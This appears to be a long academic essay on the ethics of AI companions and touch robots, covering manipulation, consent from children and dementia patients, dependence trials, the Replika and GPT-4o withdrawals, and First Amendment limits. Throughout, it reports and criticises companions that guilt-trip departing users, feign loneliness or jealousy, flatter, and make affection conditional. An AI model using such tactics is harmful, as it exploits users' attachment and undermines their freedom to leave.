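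Jealousy is a display of need directed against other people. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) suggests that models could pick it up without anyone planning it, either because training that rewards engagement teaches them the tactics of an insecure partner, or because they learn from fiction and online forums full of jealous lovers. Some users also choose a jealous companion, such as the "possessive boyfriend" character that Character.AI has offered. Those users know what they are choosing, but someone whose companion becomes jealous after months of easy conversation did not agree to that.

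Flattery is harder to classify. If a companion calls a dull poem brilliant, it gives the poet a false belief, and Noggle's account applies. But much flattery is closer to charm, which only makes people want to please the charmer and tells them nothing false. Sarah Buss argues that courtship could hardly do without some manipulation, and that people who value their autonomy would not necessarily object. Her argument is a fair defence of pet names and compliments in a romantic companion, but it weakens when users start to rely on the companion's opinion. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes participants who came to treat their companions' judgments and advice as reliable. Users who do this believe praise of their work or their marriage that they would otherwise have dismissed as politeness.

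Selling during intimacy relies on the same attachment. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) describes how companies can remove a companion's affectionate behaviour or put it behind a paywall, and reports that such changes have caused users profound distress and even grief. A company may charge openly for its product, but these users are no longer choosing among products; they are paying to get back affection that the company itself took away. Joel Rudinow, who wrote one of the first philosophical analyses of manipulation, counted pressure as manipulative when it plays on a supposed weakness that leaves the person unable to resist. A fee that a character requests during a tender conversation would fit his description, but the same fee on a price list, seen before any attachment has formed, would not.

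These accounts come mostly from interviews and users' reports, which show that the behaviour occurs but not how often. The audit by De Freitas and colleagues measured a rate, but only for replies to a goodbye. Applying that rate to flattery or sales would be a mistake. A company has most reason to hold on to a user who is leaving, so manipulation may well be more common at that moment than in the middle of a conversation.

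### Four cases

The accounts differ a good deal on concrete cases. The table leaves out the strict version of the bypassing-reason account because none of the four cases would count as manipulation under it.

| Case | Hidden influence | Faulty mental state | Pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot pats a patient's hand, then asks them to take medicine | Yes, if its designers chose the pat to raise compliance | Only if the pat suggests something false | No |
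| A companion pleads with a user not to leave | No | Yes, if leaving cannot hurt it | Yes |
| A company tunes a companion's warm tone for retention | Yes | Only if the user takes the tone for affection | No |
| A companion urges a user to call a friend | No | No | Not unless it nags |

The patient sees the robot's pat but probably not its effect on their answer. If the robot does it only to comfort a frightened person, it is no more manipulative than a nurse's hand. If its designers picked the gesture because it makes people agree, it is manipulation by Susser and colleagues' definition, although they accept that a large enough benefit can justify manipulation. A hospital could avoid much of the problem by telling patients on admission that the robot pats their hand because this makes people more likely to take their medicine. It would lose the pat's effect only if that effect depended on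 the patients' ignorance. *Tactile Contact as a Marketing Tool*, a study of touch as a way to bring crack cocaine users back to a health education programme, lists whether awareness of the touch makes a difference as a question for further research. The robot should not add that it will be disappointed by a refusal, because that would put the patient in the same position as the one with the upset doctor.

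Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, so their definition wrongly excludes an AI companion's open plea not to leave. They reply that open guilt-tripping is a failed attempt at hidden manipulation, but a plea works because the user hears it. The other two accounts both explain what is wrong with the plea. It asks the user to feel guilty towards something that, as far as anyone can tell, their absence will not hurt, and it makes a simple goodbye unpleasant.

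Suppose a company tries out several styles of conversation and keeps the one that brings the most people back. None of its messages are false or apply pressure. Perhaps no employee knows why the style works. Philosophers disagree about whether a system without intentions can manipulate. Michael Klenk, who criticises the trickery view in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, has proposed that a manipulator is someone who influences others without caring whether the method shows them a reason to do as they are asked. That describes the company well, since it tested only whether people came back.

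Disclosure would probably help less here than with the pat. Susser and colleagues assume that people can take an influence into account once they know about it, but the women who had programmed their own companions' timers still felt that the companions had chosen to write. Secrecy also cannot be the only thing wrong with the tone, because a company that adjusted the same warmth to improve how users were doing a month later would be just as secretive but much less objectionable.

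Urging a lonely user to call a friend looks harmless on every account of manipulation, provided that the companion gives its reason and then drops the subject. The companion would be manipulating the user if it said that the friend must feel abandoned when it knows nothing about the friend. This would still be manipulation if the call left the user better off, though the benefit might excuse it. Most philosophers accept that manipulation can benefit its target, and many would add that an honest way of getting the same result is preferable.

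Regulators can set limits on companions before philosophers agree on what manipulation is. Anne Barnhill argues that for many practical purposes it is enough to identify the feature of an influence that people object to and ask whether it is a problem. In a study by De Freitas and colleagues, two raters used a list of farewell tactics and agreed almost perfectly on which replies were manipulative. A regulator could similarly check transcripts for guilt, threats and invented needs. It would miss the tuned tone, which looks like ordinary kindness in a transcript and could be detected only from the company's records of its tests.

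## Users who cannot easily refuse

An off-switch protects only people who can use it. A four-year-old with a talking bear, a man with advanced dementia and a widow who speaks only to an app may all put up with a machine they would be better off refusing. They would do so for different reasons and need different remedies.

### Why refusing can be hard

Some people lack capacity, meaning they cannot understand a decision, weigh it up or communicate their answer. Capacity depends on the decision. A four-year-old can decide whether she wants a hug, but not whether a toy company may keep recordings of what she tells her bear. When someone lacks capacity for a decision, even an enthusiastic yes gives no valid permission, because the person does not know what they are agreeing to. Their refusal still counts, because a person can dislike being touched without understanding a contract.

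In other cases an institution chose the machine. A care home leases a robot, or a school puts a chatbot on every pupil's tablet, before the people who will use it have heard of it. They may be capable of deciding, but nobody has asked them. If they cannot opt out, they have not consented. Those who can opt out are able to consent, but may risk annoying the staff who bring their meals if they refuse. Even people with little at stake may go along with a machine, like the students who let the robot Cody touch them again although they preferred that it didn't.

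Someone may also have no other company or care available. This makes it hard to refuse, but it doesn't make consent invalid, just as a patient can validly agree to the only treatment there is. It also gives the supplier a lot of power over the price and terms, which is harder to defend if the product helped drive the alternatives away. One woman interviewed for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* said that when her parents opposed her going to a concert, her companion told her they might not understand how precious the experience was to her. A single remark like this is harmless and may be true, but a companion that always sides with the user against her family becomes harder to replace.

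Finally, attachment can make leaving painful, but pain alone does not undermine consent either. Divorce is painful, and that doesn't mean the couple had stayed together against their will. But if a company created the attachment through manipulation, the user's agreement to stay is as suspect as any other agreement obtained that way. And people who keep using a product they sincerely want to give up may have lost some of their capacity to decide about it, as can happen in addiction.

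When someone cannot give valid consent, clearer information or a better settings menu will not help. Another person has to decide on their behalf, while respecting their refusals. When a user can give valid consent but finds it difficult to refuse, they should keep the decision, and the remedy is to make refusing easier.

### Refusals without words

People with dementia often cannot say what they want, so their carers have had to find other ways of asking. Yves Gineste and Rosette Marescotti proposed a method of care called Humanitude in 1979, and more than 600 European hospitals and nursing homes have introduced it. In *Technical Challenges for Smooth Interaction With Seniors With Dementia*, Sumioka, Shiomi and colleagues (2021) worked out what a robot would need to practise it.

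Carers who use Humanitude seek agreement from a person with dementia before washing or dressing them. They approach from the front, with their eyes at or below the person's eye level, and come as close as 20 to 30 centimetres because dementia weakens sight and attention. They speak within two seconds of making eye contact, since a silent stare is unnerving. After the washing or dressing, they talk about what went well and promise to come back.

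They also support an arm from below instead of gripping it from above, and they touch the upper arm, shoulder or back first, because the hands and face are so sensitive that a sudden touch there can startle. On the European touch maps, however, the hands were the only area open to strangers, and in many experiments the robot touched the hand first. A robot that followed ordinary etiquette could therefore frighten the people it was supposed to reassure.

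If the person does not respond, carers use a technique called auto-feedback. They ask the person to do something, such as lift an arm. If nothing happens, they say what they are about to do, then describe it as they do it. This keeps the person informed, but it does not mean the person has agreed. The person's need for care is what justifies continuing. Humanitude's category of "necessary touch" covers contact that is unpleasant but required, such as a medical examination, but not a companion robot's hug.

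Refusals are easy to miss. People with dementia may make only slight movements or respond in unusual ways, such as blinking. Even human carers struggle to tell deliberate movements from involuntary ones, and novices often overlook these signals. A robot would have to detect the movement, decide whether it meant anything and relate it to what had just happened, because a person who turns their head away may be reacting to the hand on their shoulder or to a noise in the corridor. In 2021 the available software was poorly suited to this. Developers had tuned facial-expression recognition mainly to younger adults with posed expressions, and speech recognition needed separate work for people with dementia. Newer models are presumably better at both, but they would still need examples labelled by people who know how to interpret a particular resident's signals.

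Carers using Humanitude look for willingness and also try to produce it. They should give the impression that they have come to spend pleasant time together, not to do a job. Ending a session warmly makes the next one easier, because patients may remember feelings after they have forgotten facts. A good carer may really enjoy the visit, but a robot, as far as anyone can tell, does not, so the same behaviour from a robot would give a false impression to someone poorly placed to recognise it. The benefits for patients are also less certain than the method's spread suggests. Sumioka and colleagues cite an 88.5% reduction in aggressive behaviour, but they describe the scientific validation of Humanitude as still in its infancy.

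Some researchers expect robots to start as trainers that watch human carers and give feedback, then to assist a carer, and to take over the main role only much later. In one proposed arrangement, the robot explains what is happening while a human makes eye contact with the person receiving care and touches them. The human is then responsible for noticing a refusal, which seems right until robots can recognise one.

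### Soft robots and one-sided bonds

Paro, a robotic seal with a plush surface, requires much less of its users and responds to them with small vibrations and signs of calm. Bertoni and colleagues describe a study in which care-home residents felt less lonely after spending time with Paro and interacted more with each other during the sessions. Residents do most of the touching, so one who has had enough can usually stop stroking Paro or push it away. But a resident may not be able to move it off their lap after a carer has put it there.

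People can bond with a robot even if it is easy to put down. In *The Tactile Ethics of Soft Robotics*, Arnold and Scheutz note that people readily attribute feelings to machines that cannot return them. Soldiers have held funerals for bomb-detecting robots, and people have given presents to robot vacuum cleaners. A soft body may strengthen this effect by inviting trust and openness. Arnold and Scheutz recommend that designers aim for the kind of closeness people have with a tool. People can be fond of an old mug because they know how it feels in the hand, without supposing it is fond of them. Under this model, AI companions could not claim to be lonely or hurt, but they could still offer patience, memory and good advice.

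The tool model does require users to give up part of what they enjoy. A resident who treats Paro as a pet may know that it is not one. Arnold and Scheutz also ask whether caregivers or users should judge if a therapeutic robot works. This matters in dementia care because a quiet resident is convenient for staff but is not always content.

Some people find a machine's touch easier to accept than a person's. In *Simulating the psychological and neural effects of affective touch with soft robotics*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2024) built an armband with eight soft air cells that inflate in sequence to feel like a stroke along the arm, and compared it with strokes from a hand and a brush. Two participants who disliked being touched by others found the armband more acceptable than the hand. One described a slow hand stroke as "awkward", and the other said she wanted to resist the hand stroke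 but found the armband comfortable.

The usual worry is that people will find a robot's touch hard to refuse, but these two people find human touch harder to refuse, partly because refusing may offend the person offering it. Two people are too few to support a general claim. Still, a plain device has no feelings to hurt, and it would lose that advantage if its maker gave it a voice that sounds hurt.

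### Children

Young children can usually show that they want something to stop by pushing it away or throwing it on the floor. But they lack the knowledge to discount what a machine tells them. An adult who hears that a chatbot will be lonely without her can remind herself that it is software, whereas a four-year-old may believe a talking teddy bear that says the same thing. The main trials of emotional dependence have enrolled adults, so we can't assume from their small average effects that the effects on children would also be small.

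A parent's permission, given by buying the bear and accepting the company's terms, should be necessary but not sufficient. Parents overrule their children's refusals over toothbrushes and vaccinations because the child needs those things, but no child needs to talk to a bear. When the child puts the bear down, it should therefore fall silent instead of calling her back. A hospital has a stronger case for a robot like Huggable, which seemed to cheer up young patients, but a child who turns away from it is still refusing it.

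A teacher may tell a pupil to practise reading with a chatbot, just as she may set homework, but she has no similar reason to make the pupil accept it as a friend. If the reading tutor comes with a character that says it missed the pupil over the weekend, the school should be able to switch off the character and keep the lessons. Children's capacity also grows gradually, so any single age limit will be wrong for some children on either side of it.

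### Relief from loneliness

The case for AI companions is strongest when a person has nobody else. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) points out that they are available at any hour for little or no money, and that users don't have to worry about annoying them. Human conversation can be very scarce. Sumioka and colleagues cite a report that conversation with a bedridden dementia patient in a long-term care facility lasted only two minutes a day.

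Talking to an AI companion eases loneliness, at least for a while. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) measured how lonely people felt before and after various activities. Talking to a companion helped about as much as talking to another person and more than watching YouTube videos, and people underestimated how much it would help. In another experiment, a companion reduced loneliness over a week. The effect seems to depend mainly on whether users feel heard, which mattered more than how well the chatbot managed the conversation.

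The researchers compared companions with other activities, so the benefit comes from more than having something to do. But talking to another person in an experiment is not the same as talking to a friend, and a week is too short to show what happens to a user's existing friendships. Users can also feel relief and still regret turning to an AI. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* felt sad about venting to one "because it feels like I have no one else".

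### Trials of dependence

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the best-known experiment on dependence. Researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, each combining a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen).

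On average, participants became very slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. But every group used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain both changes. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialising less and more dependent on it. Dependence, which meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress without it, was low after the first week, at 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. Average use was 5.3 minutes a day and the heaviest user averaged under 28, so the trial cannot show what happens to someone who talks to a companion all evening.

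When time spent was held equal, both voices were associated with less dependence than text. This result is hard to interpret because the voices also led people to talk for longer (5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for text), so holding time equal removes part of their effect. People may enjoy an expressive voice more and still find it worse at respecting their boundaries. An automated classifier judged that the expressive voice ignored users' boundaries in 14% of its messages, compared with 3% for text, for example by failing to recognise that someone needed space.

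In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) varied a chatbot's warmth by adjusting the internal activity of an open model, Llama 3.1. The five versions ranged from cold and formal to acting eager for a relationship. In their main trial, 2,028 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 had a single conversation.

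The warm versions were more engaging than the cold ones by 11 points out of 100 in the first conversation, but by only 4 points in the twentieth. Attachment lasted better than engagement. People who talked to warm versions were 6 points sadder when conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Across all versions, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, a pattern that psychologists associate with dependence.

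That 23% includes people who talked to the cold versions, so it does not measure the effect of warmth. A warm version produced about one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when they also discussed personal and emotional matters. "Wanting" here meant sadness at the end of conversations, which rose mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the risk may be better described as displacement of healthier activities than as addiction.

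The researchers also detected no lasting benefit from attachment. After a month, people who had used warm versions were no better or worse off in emotional or social health than people who had used cold ones. Attachment was highest with moderate warmth, and the warmest version put people off. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to that moderate setting. A company that tuned a companion for appeal would therefore probably end up near the level of warmth that makes people most attached.

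*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a longer, observational study, surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. Heavier users at the start tended to be heavier users at the end, and those who were still using chatbots intensively had lower well-being. They also spent less time with other people in person, which statistically accounted for most of the link between intensive use and lower well-being. The associations were small. Each additional standard deviation of early use was associated, through continued use, with well-being 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations lower. By the second survey, 108 of the 439 had stopped using Character.AI, so many people do manage to leave.

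| Study | Length | What the researchers assigned at random | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | One session, and one week | A companion or a different activity | Less loneliness with a companion |
| Fang and colleagues | Four weeks | Text or voice, and the topic | More loneliness and dependence among heavier users |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | The chatbot's warmth, the topic, and its memory of earlier chats | More attachment to warm versions, with no gain in health |
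| Zhang and colleagues | About a year | Nothing | Lower well-being among people who kept using chatbots intensively |

These results are compatible, because a conversation can help on the night without making a difference by the end of the month. The most worrying findings, on heavy use, are the weakest evidence of cause, because participants chose how much to use the chatbot. Lonely people may talk to it more, long conversations may take time away from friends, or something else, such as an illness, may cause both loneliness and heavy use. Zhang and colleagues measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they cannot tell whether users had withdrawn from friends or had always seen little of them. They also lost 63% of their original participants, and those who dropped out had tended to be heavier users with higher well-being.

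A trial could settle whether heavy use causes loneliness or loneliness causes heavy use by asking heavy users to give up their companions for several months, but that might cause the distress that worries researchers. The answer has limited bearing on whether users can easily refuse. If loneliness drives heavy use, the heaviest users have the least other company, and leaving is hard for them even if the companion did nothing to isolate them.

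### When a companion changes or disappears

Users can also lose a companion without choosing to. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company removed erotic role-play for users everywhere. Companions that had been flirting now answered, "let's change the subject". On Reddit, users described heartbreak and rejection, and moderators posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March the company let people who had signed up before February restore the old behaviour.

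De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024) analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from the weeks around the removal in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*. Users wrote about 24 positive and 23 negative posts a day before the removal, and 60 positive and 141 negative posts a day after it. There was no similar shift in the same period of 2022 or after a different update in June 2023, so the removal very probably caused the shift. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that the share of posts about mental health rose from 0.13% to 0.65%.

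In a survey by the same researchers, 101 Replika users felt closer to their Replika than to a close friend, though not as close as to a close relative. In another, 120 users expected to mourn its loss more than that of a favourite car or brand but less than that of a pet. Both surveys recruited people from Replika's online communities, whose members are probably more attached than most users. *Alignment Is Not Enough* summarises a study in which Laestadius and colleagues analysed 582 Reddit posts and found that dependent users felt Replika had needs they had to attend to.

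Users can form similar attachments to general-purpose chatbots. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and removed most users' access to the older model. Users protested, and OpenAI restored it within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% concerned reliance on it for work and other practical tasks. Many users also resented having no choice, and one wrote, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The posts came from only 381 accounts, so they cannot show how most users felt.

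OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT again on 13 February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 posts about the model from August 2025 to March 2026. Users described their relationship with the model and questioned whether its replacement was adequate and whether OpenAI's decisions were reasonable. They had also complained about changes while the model was still available. From September 2025, ChatGPT could switch models partway through a conversation on a sensitive or emotional topic, whichever model the user had picked. OpenAI presented this as a safety measure, but a user could lose the familiar voice when they were most upset.

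*A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) describes such losses as unusual because they are abrupt, they happen to all users at once, and other people may not regard the grief as legitimate, so mourners get little support. Grief shows that people were attached, not that the attachment was bad for them, since people also grieve after good marriages. It also shows that a sudden withdrawal can hurt, even when it is intended to protect somebody else. The Italian order was partly about children, but adults around the world suffered much of the harm because of how the company responded.

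*The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared Japanese and English reactions in the first 48 hours and found large differences. It recommends gradual changes, clear schedules and a period when both the old and new models are available. Notice alone did not prevent protest in 2026, but it at least gives people time to say goodbye, save their conversations and find other support.

### The resident and the robot

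Suppose a care home leases a padded robot that talks and gives hugs. One resident, a retired teacher with mild dementia, has few visitors. She takes to the robot at once, tells it about her pupils and hugs it every afternoon. Nine months later the lease ends. She searches the corridors, asks where her friend has gone and sleeps badly for weeks.

All four difficulties are present to different degrees. She can very likely decide whether she wants a hug this afternoon, but she may not remember that a leasing company owns the robot, or understand what happens to the stories she tells it. The home chose the robot, she has little other company, and by the end she is attached to it.

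Her pleasure is good evidence that she welcomed the hugs, and withholding them because she could not understand the contract would have protected her poorly. Someone else needed to agree to the lease and the handling of her data, preferably a relative or an advocate rather than the staff whose work the robot lightens. She could decide about the hugs herself, but the robot or a carer should have asked her each time, because she may have forgotten agreeing the day before.

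HuggieBot's rules would need adapting. A resident in a wheelchair cannot accept a hug by walking towards the robot, and a frail one may be unable to lean back hard enough to make it let go. The robot should release a frail resident at a much lighter push, or when she stiffens or turns her head away. Until it can recognise these signs, a carer should stay close by.

Her distress does not prove that the home was wrong to introduce the robot, since residents are also upset when a favourite nurse leaves. But the home knew when the lease would end, and she suffered from a decision she had no part in. The home should have arranged to keep the robot for as long as she was likely to want it, or planned the ending before she first hugged it. Staff also cannot assume that her sadness will end once she forgets the robot, because in dementia feelings may outlast the memory of what caused them.

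What the home should do now depends on why the robot was removed. If the only reason was money, the home should try to get the robot back. If the robot had gradually replaced visits from staff, more human company is the better remedy. Sumioka and colleagues cite evidence that human contact is the most enjoyable and longest-lasting intervention for people with dementia. If staff removed the robot because they found the friendship undignified, that is a weak reason, because she was enjoying herself and nobody was worse off. They could instead follow Arnold and Scheutz's advice and keep the hugs but switch off any lines about missing her.

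If the home has to remove the robot permanently, it could shorten the robot's visits over several weeks while a carer the resident likes sits with her at the same hour. On its last afternoon, the robot should leave out the final step of Humanitude, the promise to come back.

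## The argument from touch to companions, premise by premise

A robot that hugs people and a chatbot that they confide in seem to call for some of the same rules. The argument for treating them alike has four premises:

1. A machine may touch a person only with that person's consent, which they can withdraw at any time.
2. The reasons for this rule are that people should control intimate influence on them, that a machine's maker has more power than the person it touches, and that touch can persuade people without their noticing.
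3. These reasons also apply to AI companions that work on people's emotions.
4. No difference between touch and companionship cancels these reasons.

Companies should therefore keep AI companions within similar limits. Similar limits may be stricter or milder than those for touch, so an objection can partly succeed by showing that companions should face a weaker version of a rule for touch.

### An unsettled rule

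The touch literature recommends consent, but researchers have not agreed on a rule. Barrow and Haggard, who argue for consent at greatest length, say they developed no actionable guidelines or red lines for engineers. They hesitate even to say that a device should never cause pain, since pain can be a useful warning. As far as they knew, none of the problems they described had yet arisen in practice. Van Erp's ten rules did not mention permission. A critic can fairly object that the argument starts from a norm that experts on touch still regard as unfinished.

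The best reply is that the norm is much older than robots. Douglas and Forsberg (2021) explain in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity* that under English law, touching someone without consent can be a crime, a civil wrong or both. They quote the 1984 judgment in Collins v Wilcock, which held that "every person's body is inviolate". In that case, a police officer who was not making an arrest took hold of a woman's arm because she would not stop to talk. The court held that this was battery, although the officer had not injured her. If a person needs consent to take hold of someone's arm, anyone who wants to exempt robots has to explain why.

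The same judgment allows jostling in a crowd and tapping someone on the shoulder to get their attention, and Sarathy and colleagues add an exception for emergencies. The premise should therefore be that a machine needs consent except in emergencies and for minor, customary contact. The court also indicated that the exception for tapping may not cover persistent touching of someone who is obviously ignoring it. By that standard, one message from a companion after a quiet week might be acceptable, like a tap on the shoulder, but a tenth unanswered message would not be.

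If the consent rule for robot touch gets its authority from how people must treat each other, roboticists have contributed less to the norm than the word "precedent" suggests. They have mainly worked out what the norm requires of a product, such as who holds the switch and what counts as a signal to stop.

### The body as a special case

Douglas and Forsberg imagine an intruder who enters a bedroom and injects a sleeping person with a little sterile saline. The injection has no noticeable effect, but it makes what the intruder did worse than just entering the room. He did not influence the sleeper's feelings or persuade them of anything, so the additional wrong seems to be interfering with their body. If unwanted robot touch is wrong for the same reason, the second premise gives the wrong reasons for the rule against it, and that rule does not extend to a chatbot.

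Some of Barrow and Haggard's points support this objection. They describe the skin as the body's boundary and say that a sensation on it seems to involve the self more than a sound does. They also point out that societies generally accept imprisonment as a punishment but not branding. American law makes a similar distinction. Huntington notes in *AI Companions and Family Law* that every state recognises physical and sexual abuse but only a minority explicitly regulate emotional abuse, even though survivors often describe it as more harmful.

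But the saline case shows only that interfering with someone's body can be enough to wrong them, not that nothing else matters. Douglas and Forsberg also imagine a barista who slips a mild antidepressant into a sad-looking customer's coffee, and another who slips an asthma drug into a wheezy-looking customer's coffee. Both drugs help for a few hours and interfere with the body to a similar degree. Douglas and Forsberg find the antidepressant more seriously wrong, or wrong in a different way, and suggest that people may have a separate duty not to interfere with each other's minds.

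Chatbots still differ considerably from the barista, who secretly uses a drug. Douglas and Forsberg accept that the means matter. Making someone retch by spiking their drink violates their bodily integrity, but making them retch by telling them a disgusting story does not. A companion's words are more like the story. Douglas and Forsberg also say they are not at all convinced by the case for a legal right to mental integrity. Aas, who defends such a right, reports the objections that it would be superfluous, because more familiar rights already cover the wrongs in question, and too demanding, because people have no general duty not to influence one another's minds.

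The argument about companions does not need this right. Suppose a stranger on a train knocks someone's shoulder with a heavy rucksack, and another stranger strokes their cheek. The rucksack hits harder, but most people would mind the stroke far more, because they had not offered that closeness. The touch maps support this, since the area that people let someone touch depended mainly on their bond with that person. Rules about affectionate touch therefore protect both the body and a person's control over closeness. Only the second protection extends to companions, and an unwanted "I missed you" is not as bad as an unwanted caress, so the limits on companions should be milder.

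Research on touch gives weaker support to the worry about unnoticed persuasion than the second premise suggests. Arnold and Scheutz illustrate the worry with a study in which holding a warm cup gave people warmer feelings towards others, but later, larger studies failed to reproduce the result. The evidence on the Midas touch is also mixed. The experiments on how companions reply when users say goodbye are better evidence of influence, so on this point the case for limits can rest on chatbot research without the analogy to touch.

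### People who want to be moved

Even if these are the right reasons, they may not apply to people who have chosen a companion. The students whom the robot Cody wiped had not asked to be touched. Companion users have usually downloaded the app, picked a character and perhaps paid for it. They want the emotional influence, just as people buy novels that make them cry. Barrow and Haggard say that someone who enters a cinema implicitly lets the operator control what they see, perhaps including the advertisements. By the same reasoning, a companion user has agreed to be moved, and a limit would protect them from something they want. It could also deprive lonely people of some relief. The most alarming patterns may also be uncommon. *From Reliance to Overreliance* found claims that only the AI could meet the user's needs in just five (6.9%) of the transcripts that the researchers had flagged.

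This is a good defence of starting such a relationship, but not of everything that happens later. Everyone in the hugging experiments had volunteered, and they still wanted to decide when the hug ended. Sarathy and colleagues quote the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd, who wrote that consent can turn "a battery into a boxing match", but a boxer has not agreed to be punched after the bell. Similarly, few people who sign up for affection expect it to come with conditions. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* describes companions that presented the bond as irreplaceable and made their love depend on how much the user invested in the relationship.

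The comparison with a film also fails because a film ends, whereas a companion can keep talking for as long as the company runs it. Even friends become unavailable when they move away, fall ill or get tired. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* treats the absence of a natural endpoint as one of four potentially harmful traits that deserve detailed analysis, though its account of the causes and effects is speculative. Unlike a cinema-goer, a new companion user doesn't know even roughly how much influence they have agreed to.

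Arnold and Scheutz raise a different doubt about whether the reasons for limiting touch extend to conversation. They think touch may influence people more strongly than anything a robot's software says, so a norm designed for touch might be too strict for talk. But they also advise that a robot should not present itself as having desires of its own, because people could then form manipulative or exploitative relationships with it. That advice concerns what people believe about the machine, and a chatbot that says it is lonely can create such beliefs more directly than a soft body can.

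The appeal to free choice defeats any limit that would stop adults from having an emotional relationship with a machine. It also implies that adults should be able to switch off most protections. But consent does not excuse everything. In Massachusetts, as Sarathy and colleagues note, a partner's agreement is no defence to a charge of assault and battery with a dangerous weapon during sex. A companion seldom poses that kind of danger, so the list of things an adult cannot agree to should be short. It should include giving up the ability to leave, because a user who later changed their mind would be unable to get out.

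### An app that anyone can close

Barrow and Haggard's case for consent to touch begins with the fact that people cannot shut off their sense of touch. People can choose not to read a companion's text, so this reason for asking first does not apply to a chat app.

This objection holds within a conversation the user has opened, where a companion does not need to ask permission before every kind word. But it does not cover notifications that make a phone buzz.

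The difference between physical touch and messages on a screen removes a company's duty to ask before each message, but not its duty to respect a user's decision to leave. People's ability to block something does not give others permission to impose it on them. Someone who plays loud music at two in the morning is not excused because his neighbours own earplugs. And if a company lets its character plead with users who say goodbye, it has made leaving harder and can't then cite the ease of leaving in its defence.

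A close button does little to correct the imbalance of power either. The user can leave, but the company still controls what the character remembers, how it behaves, what it costs and whether it stays available. Huntington argues that declining to regulate such an imbalance is not neutral, because it leaves the company in control.

### Words and the right to speak

The most serious difference between touch and talk, at least in the United States, is legal. The First Amendment protects speech, including speech that upsets people or changes their minds, but gives no comparable protection to touching someone's arm.

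The Supreme Court drew almost exactly this line on 31 March 2026 in Chiles v. Salazar. According to Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards*, the majority distinguished talk from medication, medical devices and "aversive physical interventions". A licensed counsellor had challenged Colorado's ban on conversion therapy, which aims to change a person's sexual orientation or gender identity, for minors. Howe (2026), in *Supreme Court sides with therapist in challenge to Colorado’s ban*, reports that eight of the nine justices agreed that the ban, as applied to her talk therapy, discriminated against her views. They told the lower courts to apply strict scrutiny, a test laws rarely pass, under which the state must show that a law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

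The ruling is a problem for anyone who wants to regulate companions. Colorado was protecting minors from licensed professionals, and there was broad medical agreement that the treatment was harmful. Oxford Human Rights Hub's *Chiles v. Salazar* calls it the first case to apply this level of First Amendment scrutiny to a state's power to protect children from harmful therapy. A state that struggles to restrict what a therapist tells a child will presumably also struggle to restrict what a chatbot tells an adult. The objection also has a moral version that applies outside America. Sermons, charity appeals and love letters all work on people's emotions, and a government that could decide which feelings words may arouse would have a dangerous power.

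One possible reply is that a chatbot's output is not speech. A mother whose 14-year-old son killed himself after using Character.AI sued the company, which argued that the First Amendment barred her claims. In a 2025 order quoted by Courthouse News, Judge Anne Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech". AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that she was wrong, and the free speech group FIRE criticises her analysis as cursory on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The case settled, so no appeal court resolved the question. The reply is a weak basis for a limit in any case because, according to the Free Speech Center, Conway let the company invoke its users' right to receive the chatbot's words, and this right does not depend on whether the machine has any rights.

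It is more promising to look at the kind of rule. Justice Elena Kagan, who joined the majority in Chiles, wrote that a law that restricted a subject without taking sides would raise a different and harder question. Rules about design can face less scrutiny still, but the decisions are inconsistent. The Congressional Research Service's *First Amendment Challenges to Regulation of Social Media* (2026) describes three rulings by federal trial courts:

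| Feature of a social media platform | What the court found | Possible lesson for companions |
|---|---|---|
| Infinite scroll | A ban was likely constitutional, because users could still reach the same posts by clicking | A state can probably regulate how the app works if users can still get the same conversation |
| Timing and clustering of notifications | The First Amendment protects them, because a limit would change when and how much the platform speaks | A state-imposed quota on unprompted messages is at risk |
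| Feeds that predict what will keep a user engaged | The platforms had not shown, at an early stage, that these feeds expressed anything | A tone chosen only for retention might get less protection, though a companion's replies are words and a ranking is not |

Limits that leave the decision with the listener have the best prospects in court. In Rowan v. Post Office Department (1970), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let householders make a company stop sending them mail they considered sexually provocative. The Court reasoned that nobody has a right to press ideas on an unwilling recipient. A law that made a companion stop after the user said goodbye, or follow a setting that blocks night-time messages, would work in much the same way. No official would have to judge whether the character's words were too emotional. A ban on companions expressing loneliness would target what the character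 says, so it would probably face strict scrutiny.

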